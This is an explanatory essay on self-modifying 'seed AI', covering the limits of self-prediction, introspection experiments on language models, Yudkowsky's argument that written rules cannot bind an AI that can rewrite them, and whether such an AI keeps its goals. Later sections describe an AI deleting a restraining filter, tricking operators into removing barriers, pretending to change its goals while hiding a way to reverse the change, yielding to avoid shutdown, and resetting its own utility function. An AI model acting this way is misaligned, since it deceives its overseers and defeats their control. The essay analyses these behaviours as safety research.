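Internal state is harder to capture than code. A system with a billion bits of memory can't, in general, store a complete copy of that memory inside itself and have room for anything else. It can examine any part of its memory, but the first part may have changed by the time it reaches the last.

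### Why there is no general test of what code does

A program with access to its own source code could pass that code to an analyser to predict its own behaviour. Turing proved in 1936 that no analyser can determine, for every program, whether the program will ever finish. This is the halting problem, and Henry Rice later extended the result to almost any question about what a program computes.

Rice's theorem applies to properties of a program's results, such as "never assigns a letter to the wrong department". If some programs have the property and others lack it, no test can give the right answer for every program. Suppose there were a perfect test, T, for never misfiling a letter. Some program A never misfiles, and another program B does. By Kleene's theorem, a third program can obtain its own text and give it to T. If T returns "never misfiles", the third program then behaves like B.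 If T returns "misfiles", it behaves like A. T is wrong either way, so there can be no such test. The same argument shows that no test can solve the halting problem, using a program that runs for ever if the test predicts that it will finish.

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so any program can count its own lines or check whether they contain the word "delete". It also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. Someone could in principle check every possible state of a real computer, but a memory of just 300 bits has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

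### Why an agent cannot always predict its own choice

A similar argument applies to an agent's own decisions. Suppose an agent has to go left or right and can consult a predictor, P, that has the agent's full source code and a description of the situation. The agent goes right if P returns "left" and left if P returns "right", so any answer P gives is false. P can avoid being wrong only by never answering, and then the agent waits forever. So no predictor that agents can consult before they act will be right about every agent.

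This agent is contrary by design, but a seed AI would have an ordinary reason to behave the same way, because it inspects itself to find and avoid mistakes. If the mail sorter predicts that it is about to put a letter in the wrong tray, it will put the letter somewhere else, which makes the prediction false.

An agent that does not react to its predictions in this way may predict itself quite well. The surest method is to run its own decision procedure on the case, but that takes as long as deciding and is much the same thing. Planning often doesn't require such a forecast. If Aisa usually carries out its decisions, it can do A with some confidence that B and C will follow, because it can decide to do them.

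### What the limits leave open

These results don't prevent anyone from verifying a particular program. Suppose one of the mail sorter's routines looks at each word of a letter once and then stops. Every letter has a finite number of words, which proves that the routine always finishes. Rice's theorem only rules out a general method that works for every program.

A designer can write code that is easy to check. Some restricted programming languages, for example, require a program to set the number of times a loop will repeat before the loop starts. Every program in such a language finishes, but some useful programs can't be written in it. Programmers have also produced compilers and operating-system kernels with machine-checked proofs that the code meets its specification.

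A seed AI could use a checker that approves a rewrite only when it finds a proof that the change is safe. Such a checker would reject some good changes, but it would not have to approve any bad ones. Löb's theorem creates a further difficulty when the new version will itself rely on proofs. Somebody also still has to write the specification. A proof can establish that a mail sorter skips letters more than 40 days old, but not that 40 days is the right cutoff.

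### Neural networks

Most of this assumes code that somebody wrote with a purpose in mind for each part. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has many billions of them. Anyone who has the file can read every weight and, with enough computing power, run the model to find out exactly how likely it is to produce each possible next word. They still do not understand how the model works, because no programmer chose the individual weights and there is no list of what they are for.

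A model does not normally read the file containing its weights when it answers a question. The weights shape its answers without being read, much as the connections between neurons shape a person's. Experiments on whether language models know themselves therefore mostly test whether a model can report on its own behaviour or activations, rather than whether it can read its own code. Activations are the temporary numbers a model computes while processing a text.

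In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models predict their own answers. They gave a model a prompt, such as the start of a number sequence, and recorded its answer. Separately, they asked the model to predict a property of the answer it would give to that prompt, such as whether the number would be even, without writing out any reasoning. Before training, models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 such examples raised the average accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o on new sets of prompts from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

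The model might have learned to predict its own behaviour from the examples alone, as an outsider could. To test this, the researchers trained a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour. Meta's Llama 70B was 17 percentage points more accurate at predicting its own behaviour than GPT-4o was at predicting Llama's, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. In another experiment, they trained a model to behave differently, and its predictions about itself shifted to match its new behaviour.

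*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives a reason for caution. Two models differ in their training data and in what they learn easily, so one might predict the other badly for reasons unrelated to introspection. These differences less easily explain the shift in predictions after retraining, though the retraining might have changed the behaviour and the predictions together.

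Even on the favourable reading, the result shows that models can predict their own behaviour, not that they understand what produces it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out internally what it would answer and then compute the property of that answer it was asked about. Similarly, a person can imagine a spider to find out whether one would make them flinch, without learning anything about their nerves. The ability was also narrow. Models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and GPT-4o did not beat the guessing baseline at predicting the third word of its own answer.

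### Reporting on internal states

A model's description of its own thinking may have little to do with what happens inside it. Training data contain many examples of people describing their thoughts, so a model can produce a convincing description without examining its own processing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations. For instance, a model might add two numbers correctly and then explain the method taught in schools, whether or not it used that method. This would be a serious fault in a seed AI, because it would plan improvements to a method it doesn't use.

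Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, set four conditions for a model's report to count as introspective. The report must be accurate, and it must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the report from its own earlier output. Finally, the model must have registered the state internally before putting it into words, though his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

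To test this, he changed the state himself. He recorded a model's activations when it was about to discuss a particular word, subtracted the average for other words, and treated the remainder as the model's representation of that concept. He then added this remainder to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before the word appeared in its answer and named the concept correctly.

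Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections did not make it more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which counts against the explanation that they simply make the model agreeable. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model said it noticed nothing, then added that the ocean remained calm. When the prompt asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual but did not mention injections, only 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

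Another of Lindsey's experiments bears on Aisa's use of "I". He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. If he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that point, the model accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. The model apparently checks its earlier activations to decide whether an output was its own. This check crudely distinguishes what the system planned from what merely happened to it, and an experimenter can fool it by altering those activations.

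Later work suggests that models detect a disturbance more readily than they identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment on large open-source models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably tell what, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection holds up across many different prompts with no false alarms, and that it comes largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This ability could alert a seed AI to a disturbance in its thinking, but not show it which part to repair.

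### How much a model can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked how much of a model's internal activity it can report. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of activations makes the model more likely to say that word, immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The "J-space" is their name for the activations that can be formed by combining a small number of these patterns. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it accounted for at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations.

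When the model reported its thoughts, it relied mostly on the small part of its representations inside the J-space. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced its representation of that sport with that of another. When they replaced only the part inside the J-space, the new sport appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they replaced only the part outside, which held about 93 per cent of the representation's variance, the new sport appeared there in only 5 per cent.

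The model also used information that was not available for it to report at the time. When it continued a passage with lines of even length, it broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-space, and a change there that shifted counts from the forties to the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count did appear in the J-space, and the same change altered one answer from 46 to 65.

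Self-inspection is full only when a system can inspect everything in itself, and these models fall far short of that. The line-length result shows that a model can report some of what lies outside the J-space when asked. But a system inspecting itself has to identify what to look up, and without any information that it was counting characters, it would have no reason to look up the count. The figure of 10 per cent also depends on the method, which finds only concepts with a single-word name in the model's vocabulary and may miss others that the model could report.

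The method is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than anything the models did unaided. An AI agent with a copy of its own weights could apply it to itself, and after the initial calculation, running it takes little compute. The agent would get a ranked list of words for each point in a text, including some lists that the researchers could not interpret. It would be studying itself as an outside scientist does, with the same file and tools, and would still have to work out what the parts are for.

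## Why written rules cannot bind an AI that can rewrite them

A system that studies its own parts will find any rules people have put there to restrain it. The best-known rules are the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories. The first forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first, and the third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two. In one story, removing the First Law would leave the equations of the robot's brain with no real solution, so a robot without the law couldn't function.

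In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described the idea of binding a self-modifying AI with written rules as a pipe dream. He thought that no physical process is friendly in itself, and that an AI able to rewrite itself would not keep a rule just because somebody had written it.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky did not number his premises, but the argument is roughly this:

1. A seed AI can change any part of itself, including its goal system and every rule its programmers wrote.
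2. A feature lasts through repeated rewriting only if the AI's self-image describes it and the AI's goals give a reason to keep it.
3. The AI will remove a rule that has no such reason, or let it decay.
4. Any restraint that lasts must therefore be something the AI wants.

The first premise is part of the definition of a seed AI. Yudkowsky inferred from it that such an AI's decision and its belief about what to decide are in some sense equivalent. If the AI believes that an outcome should have a desirability of 28, it can write that number straight into its goal system. He thought that bypassing the normal channels like this would usually be a mistake, and that the AI might well know it. Even so, programmers can't count on the AI's design staying different from what the AI thinks it should be.

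The second premise extends this to the whole design. Suppose the mail sorter's programmers once added a rule to hold letters from a certain supplier for a day, and didn't record why. If the sorter rebuilds its routing routine from a self-image that omits the rule, the new routine won't contain it, although the sorter never decided to drop it. If the self-image includes the rule but nothing in the sorter's goals explains it, the sorter will take it for dead code, which no longer does anything useful, and delete it. Yudkowsky expected many early justifications for keeping a feature to amount to "the programmers say so", with the AI or the programmers filling in the details later.

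Yudkowsky illustrated the premise with two examples with opposite outcomes. One is the fast sorting algorithm, which a mature seed AI would restore or reinvent if somebody removed it. It does not matter whether a programmer or the AI thought of the algorithm first, because the AI would have invented it anyway had it been clever enough. Yudkowsky called such features self-produced.

The other example is code that makes a young AI believe the sky is green and ignore all evidence to the contrary. Once the AI is mature enough to form beliefs about its own beliefs, it will notice the anomaly and correct it, just as the sorting algorithm will come back if the programmers delete it.

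Yudkowsky concluded that "any subgoal that cannot be self-produced is unstable". He allowed programmers to add features that a young AI could not yet produce, as long as it would eventually produce them itself. A subgoal that depends on a false belief can never meet this condition. He also warned programmers not to rely on finding a plausible justification, because people can rationalise almost anything.

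### Code as evidence

Yudkowsky argues that "code has no privileged status". On this view, a line of code is evidence that some programmer thought the AI should have it. When the mail sorter reads the line that skips letters more than 40 days old, it can infer that somebody once thought skipping them was a good idea, and then evaluate whether that person was right.

Yudkowsky's example was a craving for ice cream. Writing the craving into an AI's source code will work only if typing "I think you should have a craving for ice cream" at the console would work equally well. If the AI does not regard the programmer's opinion as a good reason to eat ice cream, the code doesn't give it a good reason either.

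An ordinary program, such as a chess program, does not treat its code as evidence of anything. Yudkowsky was describing an AI with "causal validity semantics", his name for a goal system that checks whether the causes that produced it were sound. Even in that design, some code has to perform the check. He accepted that the goal system as a whole would evaluate its own parts, and that some of this circularity might be impossible to remove.

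Yudkowsky's later *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008) criticises people who imagine that a program gives instructions to a little ghost inside the computer, which reads them and decides whether it likes them. He gives the example of students who wrote polite explanations in their programs so that the computer would understand what they wanted. He wrote that there is no such ghost, because "the program is the AI". Yet the ice cream example seems to describe such a ghost, which reads a line of code and declines to follow it.

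The two accounts are compatible if the programmers have already written the part of the AI that reads and judges the rest of its code. The AI can then reject a craving for ice cream that it finds elsewhere in the code. But if the craving is in the part that does the judging, and nothing else in that part opposes it, the AI will crave ice cream.

### Asimov's laws and the "Adversarial Swamp"

If Yudkowsky's argument is right, an Asimov-style law will fail in the same way as the green sky example. It may restrain a young AI, but a mature one will notice that its own goals do not support the rule. This objection applies even to a perfectly clear law. Hibbard's *Asimov's Laws in 1942* makes a more familiar one: laws are inevitably ambiguous and require judges, and nobody wants a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. Ambiguity would be a problem even for an AI that kept its laws for ever.

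Programmers might respond by adding more rules. Suppose they forbid the mail sorter to delete letters, then add a second rule against editing the first. The sorter might still reclassify letters as rubbish, which it is allowed to delete, so they forbid it to change its categories and then need another rule to protect that one. Eventually they have to interrupt the sorter whenever it starts reasoning about the purpose of its rules. They also have a reason to prefer stupid, simple components, because any clever one might find a way around the rules.

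Yudkowsky used the term "Adversarial Swamp" for what happens when programmers try to enforce rules against an AI's own goals. Once they do this with even a single feature, he wrote, "the whole of the AI becomes a threat". Every gain in intelligence is then alarming because it makes the AI better at defeating the rules. If the AI instead wants what the rules are meant to achieve, and its goals are consistent, greater intelligence makes it better at achieving that. Yudkowsky did not reject all safeguards, but he thought the AI would have to agree to them.

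### An earlier version of the argument

In 1998 Yudkowsky's main objection to built-in rules, which he called "coercions", was that they would drive an AI mad. He warned that an AI with irrational rules would become irrational in ways its makers did not expect. When the novelist Damien Broderick remarked on a futurist mailing list that nobody had ever taken Asimov's Three Laws seriously, least of all Asimov, Yudkowsky quoted Asimov's report that AI researchers sometimes told him the laws would serve as a good guide.

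Yudkowsky considered a rule a coercion if the AI could not have arrived at it by pure logic. Another member of the list, Michael Lorrey, proposed telling the AI to pursue its own long-term rational self-interest, hoping it would work out moral behaviour from there. Yudkowsky rejected this as another coercion and wrote that "there should be no basic rules at all", not even a rule to serve the truth. Broderick asked how any limited mortal could know in advance what another intelligence would find arbitrary. Yudkowsky replied that he had never called it easy or even achievable, only that designers should try.

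In December the philosopher Nick Bostrom joined the argument, doubting that a superintelligence would automatically be moral. He suggested building in strong moral drives that placed a great value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that the designers might get the values wrong, or the values might conflict, so he wanted an AI that looked for correct answers instead of having a particular set of answers built in. Bostrom thought designers could reduce the risk, for example with a clause that let people overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision.

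Brown (1998), another contributor, agreed with Yudkowsky on 7 December that no group of people could impose lasting artificial constraints on such a complex self-modifying system. But he asked why anyone should build one. He proposed an AI with a single goal, which would stop running once it reached that goal. It would not be fully self-aware, and it could write other programs but not recode itself while running.

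Yudkowsky (1998) replied, "Hallelujah, I finally found someone sane!", but rejected Brown's alternative because he thought the missing features were "too central to useful intelligence to be eliminated". Lenat's Eurisko, for instance, would collapse without the ability to watch and improve itself. If people had to make an AI's proposed changes by hand, he doubted that an AI without self-awareness could document them well enough for people to understand. He also saw a basic trade-off between usefulness and predictability.

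Bostrom suggested choosing a superintelligence's values so that it would not *want* to hurt people, which would make coercion unnecessary. Brown (1998) replied that even this was impossible in a system that would have to evolve. He argued that a fixed morality module would eventually break or be circumvented, and that one that could change would mutate unpredictably.

By 2001 Yudkowsky's conclusion was much closer to Bostrom's than to his own position of 1998. He wanted programmers to give the AI a starting idea of Friendliness, but still insisted that the AI be able to correct it. Two of his messages from 1999 show his position changing. In *Comparative AI disasters*, Yudkowsky (1999) imagined two AIs with almost the same design. One starts with the goal "maximize joy", has no recorded justification for it, and never checks its initial goals for one. The other does check, which is an early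 form of the second premise. In the other message, Yudkowsky listed precautions that the AI would hold as knowledge instead of orders, such as the need for a human to review any tampering with the goal system.

### Having the power to edit without a reason to

The third premise requires the AI to have a reason to remove the rule, as well as the ability. Whether it has a reason depends on where the rule is.

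Suppose the mail sorter gets 10 points for routing a letter properly and 12 for deleting it, because deletion clears the tray faster. Its programmers add a filter that blocks any deletion. Removing the filter would gain the sorter 2 points a letter, or 2,000 points over 1,000 letters. If the edit takes 50 points' worth of effort, the sorter will make it, and the filter will not stop the edit, because it blocks only deletions of letters. Suppose instead that the programmers make the sorter's goals count each deletion as a loss of 100 points. Deleting a letter then scores −88, so the sorter would gain nothing from being able to delete letters.

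The argument therefore holds for the filter, which plays no part in how the sorter judges changes to itself, but not for a restraint that is part of that judgement. If "what the AI wants" means whatever it uses to judge changes to itself, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. It is still useful to designers because it shows that the filter is in the wrong place.

Yudkowsky made much the same distinction when people told him that a self-modifying AI would simply remove any constraint. He asked where the decision to remove it would come from. *Ghosts in the Machine* explains that a Friendly AI is not a selfish AI with an extra conscience module to overrule its natural impulses: "You just build the conscience, and that is the AI." For the same reason, he thought a Friendly AI would not want to make its goals unfriendly.

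A rule may also survive because it interferes too little with the AI's goals to be worth removing. For example, a letter-sorting AI that receives no letters in Latin would have little reason to remove a ban on deleting them. An AI that never rewrites itself also keeps its rules. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib challenges the common assumption that any capable, goal-seeking system will try to improve itself, arguing that its incentives are more complicated.

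### Withholding access

Brown's proposal is aimed at the first premise. An AI that cannot write to its own code cannot remove a rule from it, whatever its goals. Lenat had done something similar on a small scale by protecting part of Eurisko's code from the rest. Yudkowsky accepted that sealing off the goal system worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but denied that it was a long-term solution.

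In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro doubts that barriers to self-modification will last, because an intelligent system will treat them as problems to solve on the way to its goals. If the software that runs it blocks changes to its machine code, the system may try to alter that software or trick a human operator into making the changes. He expected an "arms race of measures and countermeasures".

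His prediction depends on the system expecting a large enough benefit from the change and being good enough at getting past barriers. The ability to reason about its own code does not guarantee either. A barrier could hold for as long as the people maintaining it stay ahead, which may be long enough to do useful work with the system. But a barrier is a poor basis for trusting a system that has become much more capable than those people.

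Yudkowsky's other reply, that an AI without access to itself would be of little use, is less convincing now. Language models are useful without editing their own weights, so for now developers can withhold direct access without giving up the benefits of AI. The trade-off could return if a system that edits itself improves much faster than one that relies on people to approve and install each change.

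### Rules that last without a reason

Useless features may survive longer than the second premise implies. Old programs often contain unneeded code because finding out what depends on it would take more work than leaving it alone. A seed AI would face the same tradeoff. It might correctly judge that a rule serves none of its goals and still leave it in place because other work is more useful.

Biology provides a more extreme case. The genes that control the layout of an embryo's body, like the genetic code, have become very hard to change because so much else depends on them. Yudkowsky (2006) noted in a draft chapter on the risks of AI that many of these genes are still the same in flies and humans. Designers might try to protect a rule the same way, by making the rest of the AI depend on it. This would be a realistic version of Asimov's idea that a robot's brain cannot work without the First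 Law.

Yudkowsky could reply that a mature seed AI, unlike evolution, would have the foresight to design a replacement for the whole entangled system and switch over when it was ready. This should get easier as the AI becomes a better programmer. Meanwhile, a rule that blocks valuable actions makes the AI forgo more as more actions become available to it. The rules most likely to survive by entanglement are therefore the ones that interfere with the AI least, which are unlikely to be the ones people most need.

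The premise also assumes that a single goal system evaluates every feature. Brown had claimed that an AI would have only one, with no conflicting motivations. The economist Hanson (1998) objected that researchers had written many programs with conflicting goal systems and an executive module to resolve the conflicts. In such an AI, a rule might last because one part of the system supports it and the executive resolves the conflict in that part's favor. This gives designers another place to put a restraint, but the restraint would then depend on how the executive resolves conflicts over changes to itself.

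### From algorithms to goals

The sorting example is persuasive because speed is easy to measure. Nearly any AI that sorts lists has a reason to do it faster, and two AIs that disagree about which algorithm is faster can time both. Yudkowsky said the AI in the example could be "Friendly or unFriendly", since it made no difference. But if both kinds would restore the algorithm, the example is no evidence that either would restore a rule against harming people.

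The green sky example has a similar weakness as a model for rules. An AI can check its belief by looking at the sky, and a false belief about the world is likely to interfere with almost any goal. But a rule against deleting letters is not a claim about the world, so no observation can show it to be false. The example therefore gives good grounds for expecting a mature AI to discard a rule justified by a lie, but much weaker grounds for expecting it to discard a rule with no justification.

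Yudkowsky acknowledged that his argument so far technically applied only to subgoals. Extending it to supergoals is harder than it looks, because a supergoal serves no further goal that could justify it. An AI that removed everything its other goals did not support would have to remove its supergoals too.

His answer was that the goal system as a whole must hold up when judged by its own standards. The AI would treat what the programmers wrote as information about what its supergoals should be, and would correct any part that failed this test. This could work for an AI that already wants to get Friendliness right. But the joy-maximising AI would also pass, because keeping its goal is a good way to produce joy, so a goal system can be consistent and still be terrible.

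Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, draws an optimistic conclusion from a similar idea. He argues that if programmers tried to make an AI friendly and it did something dreadful, its design would be incoherent, and that the AI would probably detect this and modify itself to become more stable, and probably safer. But an AI can remove a conflict between a literal goal and its makers' intention by giving up either one. It will favour their intention only if it already gives that intention some weight.

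Yudkowsky's *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) denies that every mind contains a core of reasonableness that would override mistaken source code once it heard the right argument. This leaves his 1998 hope that an AI with no basic rules would find the correct ones without support. Suppose a rule against losing letters is deleted from the code of an AI that sorts mail. An AI that cares whether letters reach people would restore the rule. One that cares only about an empty tray would not, although it would repair its sorting algorithm just as quickly.

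## Whether a self-modifying AI would keep its goals

A seed AI can edit its goals as easily as its rules, so it needs a reason to keep them. The usual argument is that the AI would judge any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, because it has nothing else to judge by. For example, an AI that cares whether letters reach people would use that goal to decide whether to stop caring.

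In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected a Friendly AI to keep its goals friendly because it would predict that unfriendly goals would probably lead to unfriendly events, which it doesn't want. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* extended the claim to AIs with almost any goal, arguing that nearly all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from change. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is, so it serves the same purpose as the supergoals in Yudkowsky's scheme.

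The general argument that a self-modifying AI would keep its goals has three premises: the AI predicts what would happen if it changed its goals, it judges the predicted outcome by its current goals, and a successor with different goals will usually serve those current goals worse than one with the same goals. If all three are true, the AI will usually choose not to change its goals.

### Lives and stamps

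Suppose an AI wants only to save lives, and could rewrite itself to want only stamps. As a stamp collector it would still save a few lives by accident. It expects these results:

| | Lives saved | Stamps collected |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal | 100 | 0 |
| Becomes a stamp collector | 3 | 1,000 |

Suppose a rewrite would make an AI value stamps instead of lives, resulting in 97 fewer lives and 1,000 more stamps. The AI would refuse because it still values lives when it decides, although it should accept if it judged the result in stamps. If an accident turned it into a stamp collector anyway, it would refuse to change back because it would lose 1,000 stamps, so the same reasoning would lead an AI to keep bad goals as well as good ones.

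The AI doesn't have to value its goal, or itself, for its own sake. Keeping the goal is only a subgoal, worth 97 lives in this example, and it would be worth nothing if another AI were going to save the same people anyway. Yudkowsky remarked that a typical goal system would be just as satisfied if an entity with the same goals arrived from the star Aldebaran.

The AI might also refuse a less drastic change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. If somebody tries to make it want to play checkers as well, it will resist, because it would then play less chess.

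### Three ways to value a rewrite

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) puts the argument into mathematical form and finds that it fails for two of the three kinds of agent it defines. At each step in the model, an agent takes an action and chooses its utility function for the next step, then receives an observation. A utility function gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a future score by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent chooses whatever gives the highest expected total.

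Write h₁ for the history after one step, h₂ for the history after two, and so on. The agent's present utility function is u₁, and u₂ is the one it will have at the next step. A hedonistic agent scores each stage by the utility function it will have by then, so it maximises the expected value of

u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

An ignorant agent and a realistic agent both score every stage by the present utility function:

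u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

They differ in how they predict the histories. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, will go on making all its choices whatever it does to itself. The realistic agent knows that after a rewrite the new policy will make them. Faced with the stamp rewrite, the three would reason roughly as follows, if we ignore the limit on scores:

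| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of becoming a stamp collector | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Changes |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 100 | 3 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent can score even higher than it would by collecting stamps if it adopts a utility function that gives every history a score of 1. Its total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues prove that no plan can score higher. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it reset its own utility function to 1. After the reset, it has no reason to win at chess, though it may have a reason to stop anyone from reversing the change.

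The ignorant agent provably gives a plan the same value whichever self-rewrites the plan contains. An ignorant agent that saves lives has no incentive to become a stamp collector, but it might become one by accident, or damage its own circuits, because it expects to keep saving lives regardless.

For the realistic agent, the proof works by contradiction. Suppose the agent is about to adopt a policy that would act badly, by the standard of u₁, after some possible observation. The model gives every observation a chance of occurring, so the new policy has a lower expected total than the old one, and an agent that maximises the total would not adopt it. The same reasoning at each later step shows that every policy the agent adopts will choose as well as the original would have, at least in the situations it actually reaches. This theorem covers every best policy of a realistic agent, whereas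 Hibbard showed in 2012 that some best policy never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents.

The paper acknowledges that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since their value function measures performance by the original goal. The theorem is more useful for showing that the informal argument assumes an agent that can foresee how a rewrite will affect its later choices and that judges those choices by its present goals. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from a reward signal, may not meet the second condition. *Creating Friendly AI* had ruled out such agents by design, and *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* explicitly excludes agents whose only goal is reward, limiting its argument to AIs whose utility functions assign value to states of the world.

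### Changes the AI does not foresee

The model also assumes that the agent knows how each action would modify it. Everitt and colleagues name this as the next assumption to relax. It is a strong assumption, because no general method can determine what a program will do. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, observed that both the benefit of a gain in efficiency and the harm from a subtle change in goals last for the rest of a system's future. He therefore expected self-improving systems to study themselves closely before making any changes.

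But even a careful AI may accept some risk to its goals. Suppose the life-saving AI is considering a faster planning routine. It estimates a 99 per cent chance that the routine will let it save 200 lives instead of 100, and a 1 per cent chance that the routine will turn it into a stamp collector that saves 3. The expected number of lives saved is 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 3, or 198.03, so the AI should install the routine. It could still lose its goal as a result, even though it made the best choice for that goal, and such risks add up over many rewrites.

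An AI might also change its goals out of habit, without making any prediction. Yudkowsky imagined a programmer who asks an AI the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53 for eight weeks. The AI gets used to starting its answer with "six", and when the programmer asks at 7:13, it answers "six-thirteen". Yudkowsky thought that an AI would want to prevent such habits once it understood them. He expected most of them to do little harm, but thought that habits affecting decisions about the goal system could lead to catastrophe. He wanted the AI to make every such decision consciously, after looking very far ahead.

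### Goals that are not written down

An AI has to know its present goals to judge a rewrite by them. Omohundro acknowledged in his talk that designers might leave an AI's goals implicit in an algorithm. He expected the AI to make those goals explicit, because its future versions would also rewrite themselves and could reliably serve the present goals only if those goals were clear.

Several different goals may fit the same algorithm. Suppose the mail sorter's programmers wrote a routine that sends invoices to the accounts department but never stated why. The sorter might conclude that its goal is to get suppliers paid on time, or to fill the accounts folder. Both goals fit everything it has done so far, but they would lead it to rewrite itself in very different ways. The sorter can't use its present goals to choose between them, because it is trying to find out what those goals are.

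Omohundro also had a more theoretical reason to expect explicit goals. According to the expected utility theorem in economics, an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it had a utility function. An agent with inconsistent preferences can waste resources. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving from one city to the next without being satisfied. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for such flaws in itself and remove them.

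The AI can break the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, but each choice puts a different city at the top. The theorem doesn't determine which reversal would preserve the AI's goals. An AI that starts out inconsistent therefore has to change its goals to have a utility function worth protecting, and the argument for goal preservation applies only after that change.

Yudkowsky avoided some of this by assuming that programmers would build an explicit goal system. When people asked whether an AI might find curiosity more interesting than Friendliness and let it take over, he replied that they were imagining the positive feedback that strengthens some human thoughts at the expense of others. In his design, feedback could give a successful heuristic more computing power but couldn't alter a supergoal. He said that in neural networks, feedback might wipe out whole ways of thinking.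 Developers later built their most capable AIs from neural networks, so the protection he described doesn't carry over to them.

### When the goal stops referring to anything

An AI's goal could also lose its meaning even if its wording never changed. Suppose eighteenth-century engineers, believing that a vital force made people alive, had built an AI to keep as much of that force as possible in human bodies. As the AI learned biochemistry, it would stop believing in vital force, and its goal would no longer refer to anything it thought existed. Researchers call this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model of the world contains.

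If the AI applied its goal literally, it would score every possible future zero, because none would contain any vital force. It would then have no reason to prefer a successor that protects people to one that collects stamps. The argument for goal preservation depends on such a preference, so it would no longer apply, even though nobody had edited the goal.

The AI might instead translate the goal into its new concepts, but it would have to choose a translation. Suppose a hospital ward has ten patients whose brains have permanently stopped working but whose hearts still beat because they are on ventilators. The ward contains ten units of vital force if the term means a heartbeat, but none if it means a working brain. The engineers could not have had such patients in mind, so their goal doesn't settle which successor would be faithful to it.

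This problem can't arise in the model used by Everitt and colleagues, because their utility functions directly score the history of actions and observations, which keeps its meaning whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. But someone would then have to specify what saving a life looks like in camera images and other sensor readings, which is hardly easier than choosing the right concepts.

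### When giving up a goal pays

Adopting a different goal usually serves an AI's current goal worse, but not always. Suppose the life-saving AI's operators will shut it down unless it becomes a stamp collector. It expects to save no lives if it keeps its goal and 3 if it changes, so it changes. Omohundro's 2013 article gives several cases of this kind. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for adding a marketer's products to its goals. One that has lost a war might accept a change that keeps some of its old goals rather than be destroyed. A criminal system might agree to want to obey the law to stay out of prison.

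These bargains work best when the other side can check the AI's goals. If the operators could not tell a real change from a pretended one, the AI would do better to pretend to collect stamps while it went on saving lives. It might also agree to a real change but hide a mechanism to reverse it later. An AI that can show its code to inspectors can make a more credible promise, but only if they understand it.

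Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with a less reassuring example, in which an AI adopts a new goal because doing so serves its old one. The AI could give itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating would leave it worse off, and let possible attackers see this. If they believe it, they will leave the AI alone and it will never have to retaliate.

Some other exceptions depend on unusual goals. Omohundro mentions an AI whose goal is to have a utility function of zero for as long as possible, and another that expects never to need parts of its utility function and deletes them to save memory. Yudkowsky considers an AI with a goal that cannot be undone once it is achieved. After achieving it, the AI would have no further reason to preserve its goal or itself.

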